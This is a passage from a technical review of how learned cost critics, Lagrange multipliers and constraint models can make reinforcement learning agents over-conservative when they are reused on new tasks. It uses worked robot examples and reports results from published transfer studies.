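# Over-conservatism when learned safety costs and penalties are transferred to new tasks in reinforcement learning

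## Constrained reinforcement learning and the parts that can be carried to a new task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, learns how to act by trial and error. Safe reinforcement learning adds a limit on the harm the agent may cause. Learning what is harmful is hard because the agent must either encounter harm or study records of it, so engineers would like to reuse what an agent learned about danger in one task (the source task) when it starts another (the target task).

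Reused knowledge that understates the danger in the target task leads to accidents. Over-conservatism is the opposite error, in which the knowledge overstates the danger and the agent loses reward by avoiding actions that the target task's true costs and limits would allow.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. If the robot has already learned this while clearing tables, it would be wasteful to let it break more plates to relearn it while making sandwiches. What it can reuse depends on how it stored what it learned.

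### The constrained decision problem

At each step the robot is in a state s, which describes its arm and the objects around it, and takes an action a, such as closing the gripper. The state then changes to s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), and the robot receives a reward r(s,a), such as one point for each plate that reaches the sink. The probabilities P are called the dynamics. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 a plate that reaches the sink 50 steps from now is worth about 0.6 points. R(π) is the discounted sum of rewards that the robot earns on average when it follows π.

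A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c(s,a), here 1 when a plate breaks and 0 otherwise, and a cost limit d. With C(π) for the expected discounted sum of costs, the problem is:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace this formulation to Eitan Altman's 1999 work and call it the standard one. Ignoring discounting, a limit of d = 0.1 allows the robot to break, on average, one plate every ten sessions.

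The limit applies to the average cost, so a robot that breaks ten plates in one session and none in the next ninety-nine also meets it. For this reason, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that methods of this family only bound expected cumulative cost. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a constraint soft when the limit d allows some costly episodes, and hard when d equals the lowest cost any episode can have, usually zero.

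### The cost critic

To choose well, the robot needs to know what a single action will cost in the long run. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the learner trains one critic for reward and another for cost. The cost critic is a learned function Q_c(s,a) that predicts the future cost of taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. An accurate one satisfies the Bellman equation:

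Q_c(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ · E[Q_c(s′,a′)], with s′ drawn from P(·|s,a) and a′ from π(·|s′)

The cost of an action is its immediate cost plus the discounted cost of the state it leads to. Lifting a stack of four plates breaks nothing immediately, but if the lift leaves the stack wobbling and the robot can then expect to break 0.3 plates, the lift has a cost of 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.3. Training uses recorded steps to repeatedly move the left side of the equation towards the right.

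The right side contains the cost function, the dynamics and the policy, and a critic moved to a new task keeps the source task's version of all three. The policy is the easiest to overlook. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) study a safety critic, a cost critic whose output they read as the discounted probability of a future failure. They warn that if the training data include random behaviour from early in learning, the critic can rate even a cautious action as unsafe because risky actions followed it. For example, a careful grip can be rated unsafe because the robot then swung its arm into the cupboard. To limit this pessimism (overestimated cost, whether deliberate or accidental), they train the critic on the behaviour of a policy that already avoids actions the critic rates as too risky.

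### The Lagrange multiplier

The critic predicts cost, but something still has to weigh a broken plate against a delivered one. The common method folds the limit into a single objective, the Lagrangian:

L(π,λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The policy maximises this expression, while the Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 minimises it. For any fixed λ, the robot's problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, so Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the penalty for violating the constraint. At λ = 5, it is worth giving up as many as five delivered plates to save one from breaking.

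Nobody knows the right price beforehand, so the algorithm adjusts it during learning:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d))

Here α is a step size. With α = 1 and d = 0.1, a policy that breaks 0.3 plates per session raises λ by 0.2, and one that breaks none lowers it by 0.1. In Kim and colleagues' version, λ starts at zero and the same clipping stops it from going negative. If the best policy stays under the limit without any penalty, the right value of λ is zero.

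*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) takes as its standard an algorithm in which the policy looks for actions with a high value of Q(s,a) − λQ_c(s,a), where Q is the reward critic, Q_c is the cost critic and λ is the multiplier. λ and Q_c affect the policy only through their product, so a robot whose λ is twice too high behaves exactly as it would if its cost critic doubled every cost. Its overcautious behaviour alone therefore can't show which of the two needs fixing.

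### The constraint model

A constraint model is a simpler learned function than a critic because it labels single states or actions as forbidden or costly without predicting what follows. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) uses a binary classifier that takes one state and one action and ignores earlier ones. Such a classifier would forbid opening the gripper while it holds a plate above a stone floor. The definition of a constraint model contains no discount factor, dynamics or policy, which is the main reason to hope that constraint models transfer better than critics. The paper presents its model as reusable by agents with different bodies or rewards.

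An algorithm typically infers the forbidden state-action pairs from demonstrations. It compares what a careful demonstrator did with what an agent seeking only reward would have done, and forbids what only the reward-seeking agent would do. Kim and colleagues point out that demonstrations of a single task tend to give a constraint that forbids everything the demonstrator left untried, harmful or not. For example, a person clearing the table has no reason to open the bread drawer, so the inferred constraint may forbid opening it, even though a robot making a sandwich needs to. Their remedy is to learn one constraint from demonstrations of several tasks.

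The other qualification is that a constraint model judges only one step, but what it has learned can still depend on the future. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the states in which failure has already happened from the larger set of states in which failure has become inevitable, which control theorists call a backward reachable tube. A competent demonstrator enters neither set, so demonstrations alone cannot tell them apart. The paper proves that inferring a constraint from demonstrations recovers the larger set if the solver is perfect and the demonstrations cover every safe state.

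Whether a failure is inevitable depends on the robot's body. A fast arm can catch a plate that is already sliding off the counter, but a slow arm can't. A constraint inferred from the slow arm rules out sliding plates, so a fast arm that uses it will avoid situations it could have handled. Qadri and colleagues compare inferring such a constraint to learning a value function instead of a reward function, which makes planning easier in the original setting but transfer harder.

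### What can change between the tasks

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that the source and target tasks may differ in any component of the decision problem. Papers on safe transfer vary different components. Srinivasan and colleagues let the dynamics, reward and starting states change but keep the definition of failure fixed. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, keep the dynamics fixed and let the rewards and constraints change. Results for one kind of change may not hold for another, because each makes different parts of what was learned unreliable.

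- The reward or goal may change, as when the robot stops clearing tables and starts making sandwiches. A broken plate is still a broken plate, so a correct constraint model survives (one that forbids the bread drawer was never correct). The cost critic's predictions describe a robot that goes on clearing tables, and they can be wrong for one that goes on to slice bread. The multiplier is a price in units of the old reward. If every reward shrinks to a tenth and nothing else changes, the right λ shrinks to a tenth as well, and the old one is ten times too high. Feng and colleagues prove a bound on the loss of a transferred policy that grows with the distance between the multiplier in use and the target task's best one. They constrain a safety score from below where a CMDP constrains a cost from above, but the multiplier does the same job. Their result caps the loss and does not show that a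 loss of that size occurs.

- The dynamics may change. Suppose the robot gets rubber grips and drops far fewer plates. The cost critic still averages over the outcomes of the slippery grips, so it overstates the cost of every lift. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) puts the general point this way: even for one fixed policy, Q-values usually differ between tasks with different dynamics. The multiplier is suspect too, since safety now costs less reward than it did. A constraint model that labels only actual breakage stays valid, and one that also contains inevitable breakage does not. Wet plates would push the errors the other way, towards too little caution.

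- The distribution of hazards may change, for example from a kitchen full of crockery to one with two plates in it. Much depends on what the state records. If it includes the position of each plate, an accurate critic or constraint model remains accurate in principle, although it may have seen few empty counters in training. If it does not, the critic has averaged over the crowded kitchen and reports danger where there is nothing to break. With so little at risk the limit may not bind at all, in which case the right multiplier is zero.

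- The cost limit may change. The owner buys cheap plates and raises d from 0.1 to 0.5. The limit does not appear in the Bellman equation, so the cost critic keeps its meaning for the old policy, though any cut-off on its output has to move. The multiplier was tuned to the old limit and is now probably too high. A hard constraint model, such as the one Anwar and colleagues learn with a limit of practically zero, still forbids outright what the new limit would sometimes permit.

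- The training data and objective may change while the task stays the same. In offline-to-online training the robot first learns from a fixed log of past sessions and then continues in the same kitchen. During the offline stage many algorithms deliberately raise the cost critic's estimates for out-of-distribution actions, meaning actions unlike those in the log. Chen and colleagues write the offline objective as the usual squared Bellman error minus ψ times a term that grows with those estimates. Minimising it pushes them up, and during online learning ψ is zero. A warm start, which carries the policy and critics over unchanged, therefore begins with a critic trained to solve a different equation. The offline stage also does not supply a multiplier that precisely matches its policy. A constraint model has a related weakness, since it may forbid whatever the log happens to lack.

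Losses after such a warm start are good evidence of how a biased critic affects learning, but they don't show how often a new goal or gripper would bias a previously accurate critic.

### A working test for over-conservatism

A transferred policy can be judged over-conservative if its cost in the target task stays well under the limit and its reward stays below what another policy can earn within the same limit. Suppose the sandwich robot breaks 0.01 plates per session against a limit of 0.1 and makes four sandwiches, while another policy breaks 0.08 and makes nine. The robot leaves most of its allowance unused (Chen and colleagues speak of a "safe gap" below the limit) and makes fewer sandwiches as a result. The test needs the second policy to show that a higher reward is possible within the limit. That policy might be trained from scratch in the target task, or it might be a hand-written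 controller.

Low cost alone is weak evidence that a policy is over-conservative, because some tasks call for caution. Liu and colleagues give the example of a driver merging onto a highway, who should keep a larger distance in bad weather, at high speed and in sparse traffic than in slow, congested traffic on a clear day. Similarly, a kitchen robot may be right to move slowly when it handles antique porcelain on a wet counter. The quickest way to make a sandwich may also involve no plates, in which case the best policy has a cost near zero without any loss in task performance.

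Rare accidents also make the cost condition hard to measure. If the limit is one broken plate per ten sessions, a robot that breaks plates at exactly that rate still has a 35% chance of getting through ten sessions without breaking one. Over fifty sessions, the chance falls to about 0.5%. When the limit is zero, there is no gap to observe, so the test has to rely entirely on comparing rewards among policies that break nothing.

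Even when both conditions hold, the carried part may not be the cause of the low reward. A robot that has not yet learned to slice bread makes few sandwiches and breaks few plates, so its reward and its cost are both low. To show that the critic, the multiplier or the constraint model is responsible, an experimenter has to replace or correct that part, keep the rest of the learner unchanged, and check whether the reward recovers while the cost stays within the limit.

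## Performance losses reported after transfer

To show that transfer caused a loss, researchers have to compare the transferred agent with other agents on both cost and reward. Suppose a sandwich-making robot is transferred to a new kitchen and makes four sandwiches per session after a week of practice. If a robot trained from scratch for the same week makes six, transfer reduced performance, which researchers call negative transfer. If the source policy, run unmodified in the new kitchen, made five per session on the first day, the week of practice made the robot worse. If a robot with the same start but a corrected cost critic makes nine, the uncorrected critic probably held the first robot back.

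Chance strongly affects results in reinforcement learning, so comparing a single pair of runs can mislead. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) does not measure cost separately, but it shows how to count losses properly. It pairs each of 30 runs with a policy trained only on target data and counts the runs in which transfer did worse by a set margin. Pooling the data of all source tasks did worse by this margin in 18, 20, 21, 17 and 8 of the 30 runs at five increasing sample sizes, compared with 3, 8, 8, 2 and 0 for a method that selects what to transfer. Most of the safe-transfer results below are averages over five seeds (repeats with different random numbers), so small differences between them deserve little weight.

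### Warm starts from offline data

Chen and colleagues report the fullest comparisons. They trained policies and critics on fixed logs from ten simulated control environments, then continued training online in the same environments with a cost limit of 20 per episode and five seeds. The task stayed the same, and only the data and the training objective changed.

In BallCircle, a simulated ball earns reward for circling quickly and incurs cost for leaving a marked zone. The offline policy had a reward of 166.0 and a cost of 11.0. After 100 online updates of three episodes each, the agent warm-started from that policy had fallen to a reward of 54.7 and a cost of 0.0. This meets both conditions of the working test for over-conservatism, because the agent used none of its cost allowance and the offline policy had earned three times the reward within the limit. The agent trained from scratch is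 not a useful comparison at this stage, because its reward of 170.8 came with a cost of 88.9.

After 500 updates, the warm start's reward had recovered to 176.6, still well below the 241.7 earned by training from scratch and the 603.9 earned by Marvel. Marvel repairs the transfer by realigning both critics using the log before online training begins, then adjusting λ with an adaptive controller. The warm start's cost, however, was now 18.5. Because it earned little reward while using nearly its whole cost allowance, its problem is now better described as a poor policy than as excess caution.

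The results at the end of training, written as reward / cost, vary a good deal between environments:

| Environment | Offline policy | From scratch | Warm start | Repaired transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166.0 / 11.0 | 241.7 / 10.9 | 176.6 / 18.5 | 603.9 / 19.8 |
| BallRun | 262.0 / 3.0 | 315.2 / 5.6 | 132.2 / 23.0 | 306.6 / 5.5 |
| CarRun | 544.0 / 72.0 | 293.5 / 7.2 | 391.4 / 16.9 | 547.5 / 18.2 |
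| CarCircle | 265.0 / 14.0 | 115.2 / 12.7 | 141.6 / 24.1 | 341.3 / 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 113.0 / 17.0 | 1074.3 / 28.8 | 974.1 / 15.4 | 1544.8 / 20.0 |
| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39.0 | 1.5 / 0.0 | 1.3 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 0.9 |
| BallCircle, other offline method | 394.0 / 19.0 | 241.7 / 10.9 | 440.2 / 100.0 | 552.3 / 15.2 |
| CarRun, other offline method | 270.0 / 17.0 | 293.5 / 7.2 | 204.6 / 50.1 | 510.5 / 19.2 |

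BallRun is a second clear loss. The warm-started agent ended with half the reward of the offline policy and well under half that of the agent trained from scratch. It also ended over the cost limit, so it can't be called over-conservative. In CarCircle, the warm-started agent also earned less than the offline policy and broke the limit, but it earned more than the agent trained from scratch.

In CarRun, the warm-started agent earned a third more reward than the agent trained from scratch, and both stayed within the cost limit. The offline policy had earned even more, but at a cost of 72.0, so some of its reward may have depended on exceeding the limit. The repaired transfer recovered all of the reward lost in the warm start at a cost of 18.2, which suggests that most of the loss was unnecessary.

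On AntCircle, every agent trained online had costs at or near zero, probably because these agents had not learned the task rather than because they were extremely cautious. Chen and colleagues also tried a larger sequence model, which earned a reward of 161.2 after fine-tuning, though its cost of 36.4 exceeded the limit. Compared with that reward, the difference between 1.3 and 5.6 looks trivial.

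The first six rows of the table use CPQ, which deliberately raises the predicted cost of out-of-distribution actions. The last two rows change only the offline algorithm, replacing CPQ with BEAR-lag, an offline method for ordinary reinforcement learning with a Lagrange multiplier added. With BEAR-lag, the warm-started BallCircle agent ended at five times the cost limit. An agent's caution after a warm start therefore depends a good deal on how the offline stage trained the critics, and a warm start does not in itself make an agent cautious.

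The agents in the from-scratch column had little training. Chen and colleagues say they used 120,000 environment steps for BallCircle, while an earlier implementation of the same online algorithm used 1.5 million. The 241.7 figure is a fair comparison at equal training, but it doesn't show what an agent could eventually learn from scratch.

#### Which inherited part was responsible

An inherited multiplier can't explain these losses. Chen and colleagues state in their main text that all the baselines used their adaptive controller for λ, which computes the multiplier from recent costs, but in an appendix they describe the warm start as running without it. This discrepancy matters less because, in a further experiment, the plain warm start began at λ = 0 rather than at a value left over from the offline stage. Starting from a hand-picked λ improved the result but still left it short of the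 repaired transfer. Using the controller without repairing the critics gave results much like those of the plain warm start.

Chen and colleagues attribute much of the agent's reluctance to explore to the pretrained cost critic, because it assigns low costs to actions like those in the log and high costs to the rest. But the cost critic can't fully explain this reluctance. It affects the policy only through λ, and a λ that starts at zero stays at or near zero while the cost is under the limit. The cost critic should therefore have had almost no direct influence on the agent's behavior during the overcautious early phase.

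Their own BallCircle ablation, in which they repaired one critic at a time, points the same way. All of these runs used the adaptive controller:

- Repairing only the cost critic gave a reward of 64.1 at a cost of 5.3, which is lower than the plain warm start's final reward.
- Repairing only the reward critic gave 364.7 at a cost of 11.2, though with large differences between seeds.
- Repairing both gave 511.3 at a cost of 16.9, and an added bonus for actions about which the policy was uncertain brought this to 603.9 at 19.8.

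The reward critic seems to account for more of the loss than the cost critic, although the cost critic clearly matters once the reward critic is corrected. Before the repair, the reward critic tended to predict higher returns for starting points where the policy earned lower ones. The rank correlation between predicted and actual returns was −0.39 on starting points drawn from the log.

The cost critic may still be the original cause of the problem. CPQ trains the reward critic to count future reward only from actions whose predicted cost is below a threshold. An action that the cost critic wrongly flags as dangerous therefore also looks unrewarding, even when λ is zero. This is an inference from the training equations, and Chen and colleagues did not test it separately.

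Some of the loss in BallCircle might have occurred even without a cost constraint. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes poor fine-tuning in tasks with no such constraint to the systematic bias that a critic picks up from long training on offline data.

### Robots moved to new obstacles

In *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Knight and Achiam (2020) changed the hazards between training and transfer. Their simulated robots earned reward for moving down a long, cluttered hallway and incurred cost for touching obstacles, which they saw through a depth camera. One robot, Point, controls its speed and heading directly, while the other, Doggo, has four legs and must learn to walk. Both trained with walls as the obstacles, which were then replaced with poles or with humanoid figures that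 moved according to recordings of real people.

The reward function stayed the same. So did the cost function for poles, but with humanoids the robot paid only for its first contact with each figure, because a figure could fall on top of it. The cost limit was 0.01 per step, or about 10 over a full episode of 1,000 steps. The table compares robots trained from scratch among the new obstacles with robots that had only ever seen walls, again as reward / cost:

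| Robot and new obstacles | From scratch | Transferred without further training |
|---|---|---|
| Point, poles | 1090 / 0.4 | 756 / 1000 |
| Point, humanoids | 1040 / 16 | 935 / 5.5 |
| Doggo, poles | 800 / 1.8 | 877 / 3.1 |
| Doggo, humanoids | 965 / 2.2 | 946 / 3.9 |

The Point robot lost 31% of its reward among the poles while its cost rose to 1,000. Since an episode has at most 1,000 steps, the robot must have been in contact with a pole almost constantly. Knight and Achiam mention that a robot that has never seen round objects can get stuck between them, where it makes little progress and keeps incurring cost for contact. Poor transfer can thus reduce both reward and safety, and the drop in reward alone might be mistaken for excessive caution.

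Point's result among humanoids looks more like over-conservatism, since it earned 10% less reward than the robot trained from scratch and had about a third of the cost. But the robot trained from scratch had a cost of 16, above the limit of about 10, so its higher reward does not show that a policy within the limit could have earned more. Doggo transferred well in both cases, and among the poles it earned somewhat more reward than the robot trained from scratch.

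These figures measure only the transferred policy. A robot that has stopped learning doesn't use its cost critic or multiplier, so the table can't show whether either would have hindered further training. Knight and Achiam continued training with Doggo and report that it reached reward comparable to training from scratch, with much less total cost during training. They attribute this mostly to the similarity between the two environments.

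A later experiment on a real robot arm found a similarly mixed loss. In *FOSP*, Cao, Xin and colleagues (2025) trained an arm from 200 recorded movements to reach a target without touching obstacles. They then tested it 20 times on each of three new tasks, which changed the shape of the obstacles, changed the shape of the target, or added obstacles. After 40 fine-tuning updates, success rose from 40% to 65% with the reshaped obstacles, from 30% to 60% with the reshaped target, and from 20% to 50% with the added obstacles. Collisions fell from 50% to 20%, from 50% to 30%, and from 60% to 20%, respectively. Before fine-tuning, the arm was if anything not cautious enough. The experiment compared it with another fine-tuned method but not with an arm trained from scratch on the new tasks, so it shows that fine-tuning helped but not how much the earlier training did.

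Cao and colleagues' simulations show weaker signs of caution, and the task did not change in these experiments. They tested SafeDreamer, an existing method that learns a predictive model of its environment. When trained offline and then online, it had an average reward of 12.5 and a cost of 1.01 over five tasks. A version trained only online had a reward of 12.9 and a cost of 1.77. Cao and colleagues suggest that the constraints learned offline made the agent more sensitive to safety. But the difference in reward is small, and the online-only version also planned ahead while acting, which may explain the results just as well.

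### New dynamics and new goals

A short search of work from 2025 and 2026 found few studies that change the dynamics or the goal and report both reward and cost. The most informative, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), trained a cautious driving policy in a simulator, then continued training it on a real remote-controlled race car. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five seeds, the final policy earned roughly twice the reward of the simulator policy, and the car stayed within the cost limit throughout training.

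The simulator policy therefore earned only about half the reward that the limit allowed. Much of this shortfall was deliberate, because Wendl and colleagues want a starting policy that remains safe under every version of the dynamics they consider plausible. Some of it may not come from caution, since a policy tuned to a simulator can also drive a real car poorly. The experiment measures the loss for the whole policy and does not isolate the effect of a transferred cost critic or multiplier.

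Wendl and colleagues ran the same kind of test on five simulated tasks, training policies under altered dynamics and then continuing under the true ones. Their method stayed within the safety limit on all five tasks and performed at least as well as any competitor that also did. But every competitor started from the same cautious policy, so the comparison shows which method improves that policy best, but it doesn't show whether an agent without it would have learned more.

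A deliberate safety margin need not reduce reward much. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent in many slightly different simulators and increases the cost of each action according to how much the simulators disagree about what happens next. The researchers acknowledge that the agent may avoid rewarding regions that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation, and their safety guarantee does not limit that loss. Yet on two real robots they report performance equal to or better than that of standard training across varied simulators without the added cost. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) takes a related approach to automated driving, in which the deployed policy uses only the higher-cost outcomes that its cost critic predicts.

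There is less evidence on transfer to changed goals. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) reports that when a simulated robot switches from pressing buttons to reaching goals, transferring a frozen safety representation along with the policy works better than transferring the policy alone, so reusing knowledge about danger helped in this case. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, list negative transfer among the problems their lane-changing method is meant to solve. They report lower safety costs with "competitive task efficiency", which could include a modest loss of reward.

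*SafeAdapt* (2026) compares an unmodified source policy, ordinary fine-tuning on a second task, and fine-tuning that keeps the policy's parameters inside a set certified as safe for the first task. The third approach could limit performance on the second task, because the certificate guarantees only that the agent stays safe by the standards of the first. If the set contains no policy that does well on the second task, fine-tuning within the set can never produce good performance on it.

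*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports a performance gain, not a loss, when permissions were expanded after training. It compares agents trained only to complete tasks with agents that also received safety training, and tests both on new resource-allocation problems. Under restricted permissions, violations that benefited the agent fell from 45.2% to 27.4% of 62 matched runs with safety training. Under expanded permissions, where an over-conservative agent would have kept holding back, the safety-trained agents got more real work done than the task-only agents.

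## How a transferred critic or constraint model blocks useful actions

Most of the comparisons above measured a whole transferred agent, so they don't show how a single reused component blocks useful actions. This is easiest to see in Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), the algorithm Srinivasan and colleagues built around their safety critic. SQRL transfers the critic to the target task unchanged and uses it to block individual actions.

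### From a predicted risk to a forbidden action

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the agent practises where failures do no harm, for example in a simulator. A signal I(s) is 1 if the state is a failure, such as a fall, and 0 otherwise, and a failure ends the episode. The safety critic learns to satisfy a version of the Bellman equation:

Q_safe(s,a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ_safe · E[Q_safe(s′,a′)]

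The value is 1 if the agent has already failed. Otherwise it is the average value of what comes next, multiplied by a discount factor γ_safe, so failures further ahead count for less. Srinivasan and colleagues use 0.7 by default, so a fall that is certain to happen in ten steps counts as a risk of only about 0.03.

The agent compares these values with a threshold ε, 0.1 by default. In a step called masking, it samples several actions from its policy, discards those with values above ε, and chooses among the rest roughly as the policy would have. During pre-training, the agent favours actions just below the threshold because the critic learns most from them about where the boundary lies.

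In the second stage, fine-tuning, the policy trains on the target task's reward while the critic and ε stay fixed. Masking continues, and the policy's objective gains a penalty term λ(ε − Q_safe(s,a)), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier adjusted during training. If the critic overestimates an action's risk, the mask therefore stops the agent from taking that action, and the penalty trains the policy to stop proposing it.

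If none of the sampled actions passes the mask, the agent takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. Srinivasan and colleagues observe that these actions typically steady the robot and limit how much reward it can collect for the rest of the episode. The Bellman equation may explain why. Standing still, where that is safe, delays the danger by one step, so with γ_safe = 0.7 its predicted risk is only 0.7 times the average risk of the policy's next actions. The robot then faces the same choice, so it may keep standing still until the episode ends.

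The fallback can also start by chance. If 5% of the policy's proposals pass the mask and the agent samples 20, it finds no permitted action 36% of the time.

### What the safety guarantee assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent passes through during fine-tuning has a discounted failure probability of at most ε. The proof needs four assumptions, which they make for the analysis and not for their experiments:

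- The critic gives the true failure probability for every state and action the agent experiences.
- Any step that can lead into a failure state does so with a probability greater than ε.
- The pre-training data cover the states and actions that occur during fine-tuning.
- Every safe state has at least one action that can lead to another safe state.

New dynamics break the first assumption, because even a critic that was exactly right on the source task learned that task's probabilities. They can also break the second, for instance if better grip reduces a large risk to a small one. A new goal breaks the third if it leads the agent into places it never visited, and it weakens the first because the agent now behaves differently after each action. The fourth often still holds under a new goal, but it guarantees only that a safe action exists, and the critic may rate that action above ε.

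The theorem also limits only failures and guarantees nothing about reward. A critic that overstates every risk violates the first assumption, yet the agent would probably fail less often than the theorem allows. An engineer who checks only whether failures stay below ε will miss over-conservatism.

### A bridge that becomes less slippery

Suppose a robot has to cross a bridge in five steps. At each step, it slips off with probability 0.06 in the source task and 0.01 in the target task, where it has better feet. The goal, the bridge and the definition of failure stay the same, so only the dynamics change.

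Leaving out the discount, the critic's values can be worked out backwards from the far end. The last step has a risk of 0.06. The step before it has a risk of 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.06, or about 0.12, and so on:

| Steps left to cross | Risk in the source task | Risk in the target task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

With ε = 0.1, the source critic blocks the step onto the bridge because its risk estimate, 0.27, is well above the threshold. The true risk in the target task is 0.05, so the crossing meets the threshold there. A robot that started in the middle of the bridge would be even worse off, since the source critic permits only the last step forward.

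How much the robot loses by avoiding the bridge depends on the other route. Suppose it earns 1 point for arriving and loses 0.02 for each step, and a safe path around takes 15 steps, so that path is worth 0.70. In the source task the bridge was worth about 0.65 on average, so the robot lost nothing by avoiding it. In the target task the bridge is worth about 0.85, so the robot loses about 0.15 per trip by following the inherited veto. If the transfer went the other way, from good feet to slippery ones, the critic would send the robot onto a bridge where it falls more than a quarter of the time.

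The example makes two simplifications. It ignores the guarantee's second assumption, which the bridge violates in both tasks because a slip probability of 0.06 or 0.01 is neither zero nor greater than ε. It also leaves out the discounting that SQRL uses. With γ_safe = 0.7, the source critic would rate the whole crossing at about 0.11, just above the threshold. With 0.65, the value Srinivasan and colleagues used for navigation, the rating would be about 0.09 and the critic would allow the crossing. Whether the critic blocks a useful route can therefore depend on a discount tuned for the source task.

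### A new goal beside an old hazard

A critic can also block a harmless action when the dynamics stay the same. Suppose a robot steps over a raised door sill, with a 0.04 chance of stumbling. In the source task, it then turned left across wet tiles to reach the sink, with a 0.08 chance of falling. In the target task, it turns right across dry carpet to reach a cupboard.

Without the discount, the source critic's risk estimate for stepping over the sill is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.08, or about 0.12. This is above ε = 0.1, so the mask blocks the step. For a robot that will turn right, the true risk is 0.04. The extra risk of about 0.08 comes from what the source policy would have done afterwards, and the critic cannot separate the two risks.

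In theory, training the critic on the masked policy should keep such errors small, because the mask would have ruled out the left turn itself if the tiles had carried a risk of 0.3. In practice, Srinivasan and colleagues collect their data with the masked policy but compute the right side of the Bellman equation with actions from the unmasked one. They do this because the critic is too pessimistic at the start of training and wrongly rejects most safe actions, including those that would lead to more reward. As a result, the critic's estimates can include the risk of later actions that the mask would have prevented, so the left turn may still raise the sill's estimated risk.

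### What SQRL's experiments found

All three experiments took place in simulation. In the quadruped task, the robot first learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second, and then the goal changed to 0.4. With SQRL, it fell around 5% of the time while learning the faster gait, and the same learner without a safety critic fell about three times as often. SQRL also learned faster and more steadily. A fall ends the episode and prevents further reward, so a veto that prevents falls can also raise reward. In a variant that changed the dynamics, the researchers increased the friction of the feet by 25% and report that the method still worked.

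In a smaller comparison on the same robot, Srinivasan and colleagues ran SQRL with and without training the critic on fresh data from the current policy during pre-training. With the fresh data, the robot earned significantly more reward at the faster speed, which they attribute to a less pessimistic critic. This comparison bears more directly on pessimism and comes close to the controlled test described earlier.

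The navigation task has a real version of the bridge, a narrow strip between two lava pits. An agent whose movements include random noise has to reach a goal on the other side. Over several trials, it consistently took the long way around both pits with ε = 0.05 and went straight between them with ε = 0.2. This comparison shows how large the effect of a biased critic could be, although it doesn't measure a transfer loss because only the threshold varied. Under masking, a critic that estimates every risk at four times its true value permits the same actions at ε = 0.2 as an accurate critic does at ε = 0.05, so the agent could take the long way around. An engineer could in principle offset such a bias by resetting ε.

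In the third task, a simulated hand rotates a cube. The goal changed from a quarter turn in pre-training to one and a half times that in fine-tuning, but the definition of failure, dropping the cube, again stayed the same. Srinivasan and colleagues found that the policy "can be overly cautious". It dropped the cube less often than the unconstrained agent but performed worse.

This is the most direct report of over-conservatism from a transferred safety critic, but it doesn't pass the working test, because the unconstrained agent may have earned its extra reward by risking more frequent drops than the limit allows. An agent with a critic retrained on the larger rotation might have been a fairer comparison.

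### Labels that cover too much

A constraint model can block useful actions without predicting anything. Suppose two doorways connect a kitchen to a dining room, and the person who gave the demonstrations always used the left one. The inferred model may forbid the right doorway, along with anything else the demonstrator didn't try. If the new goal is a table two metres beyond the right doorway, the robot may have to walk fourteen metres through the left one. If the goal is in a pantry that can be reached only through the right doorway, there is no permitted route for the robot to learn, however long it trains.

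The number of wrong labels is therefore a poor predictor of how much performance is lost. Hundreds of wrongly forbidden spots on an open floor may add a few steps to the robot's path, while a single one in a doorway can make it fail the task.

The label's effect also depends on how the learner uses it. A hard mask blocks the doorway immediately. A Lagrange multiplier with a constraint limit close to zero blocks it more slowly, as λ keeps rising for as long as the robot enters the forbidden area. Only a fixed penalty leaves the doorway usable, because the robot will still go through when the reward for reaching the goal exceeds the penalty.

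Kim and colleagues raise a similar objection to an extreme version of this approach, in which the learner treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and may only mix demonstrated trajectories. Such a learner is safe but can't generalise meaningfully, and they warn that it might be extremely suboptimal on any new task.

In the bridge example, a correct one-step label such as "in the lava" still applies to the same places when the robot gets new feet, but the critic's estimate of 0.27 becomes wrong. If only the label is transferred, the robot can use its own crossings to learn a new critic that estimates 0.05.

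The disadvantage of the label is that it marks danger only once the robot is in the lava. At a risk of 0.05, the robot will fall about once in every twenty crossings while it learns. The critic would have predicted a high risk beforehand. That prediction is wrong in this case, but it would have been correct if the new feet had been worse.

### Labels that depend on the robot's body

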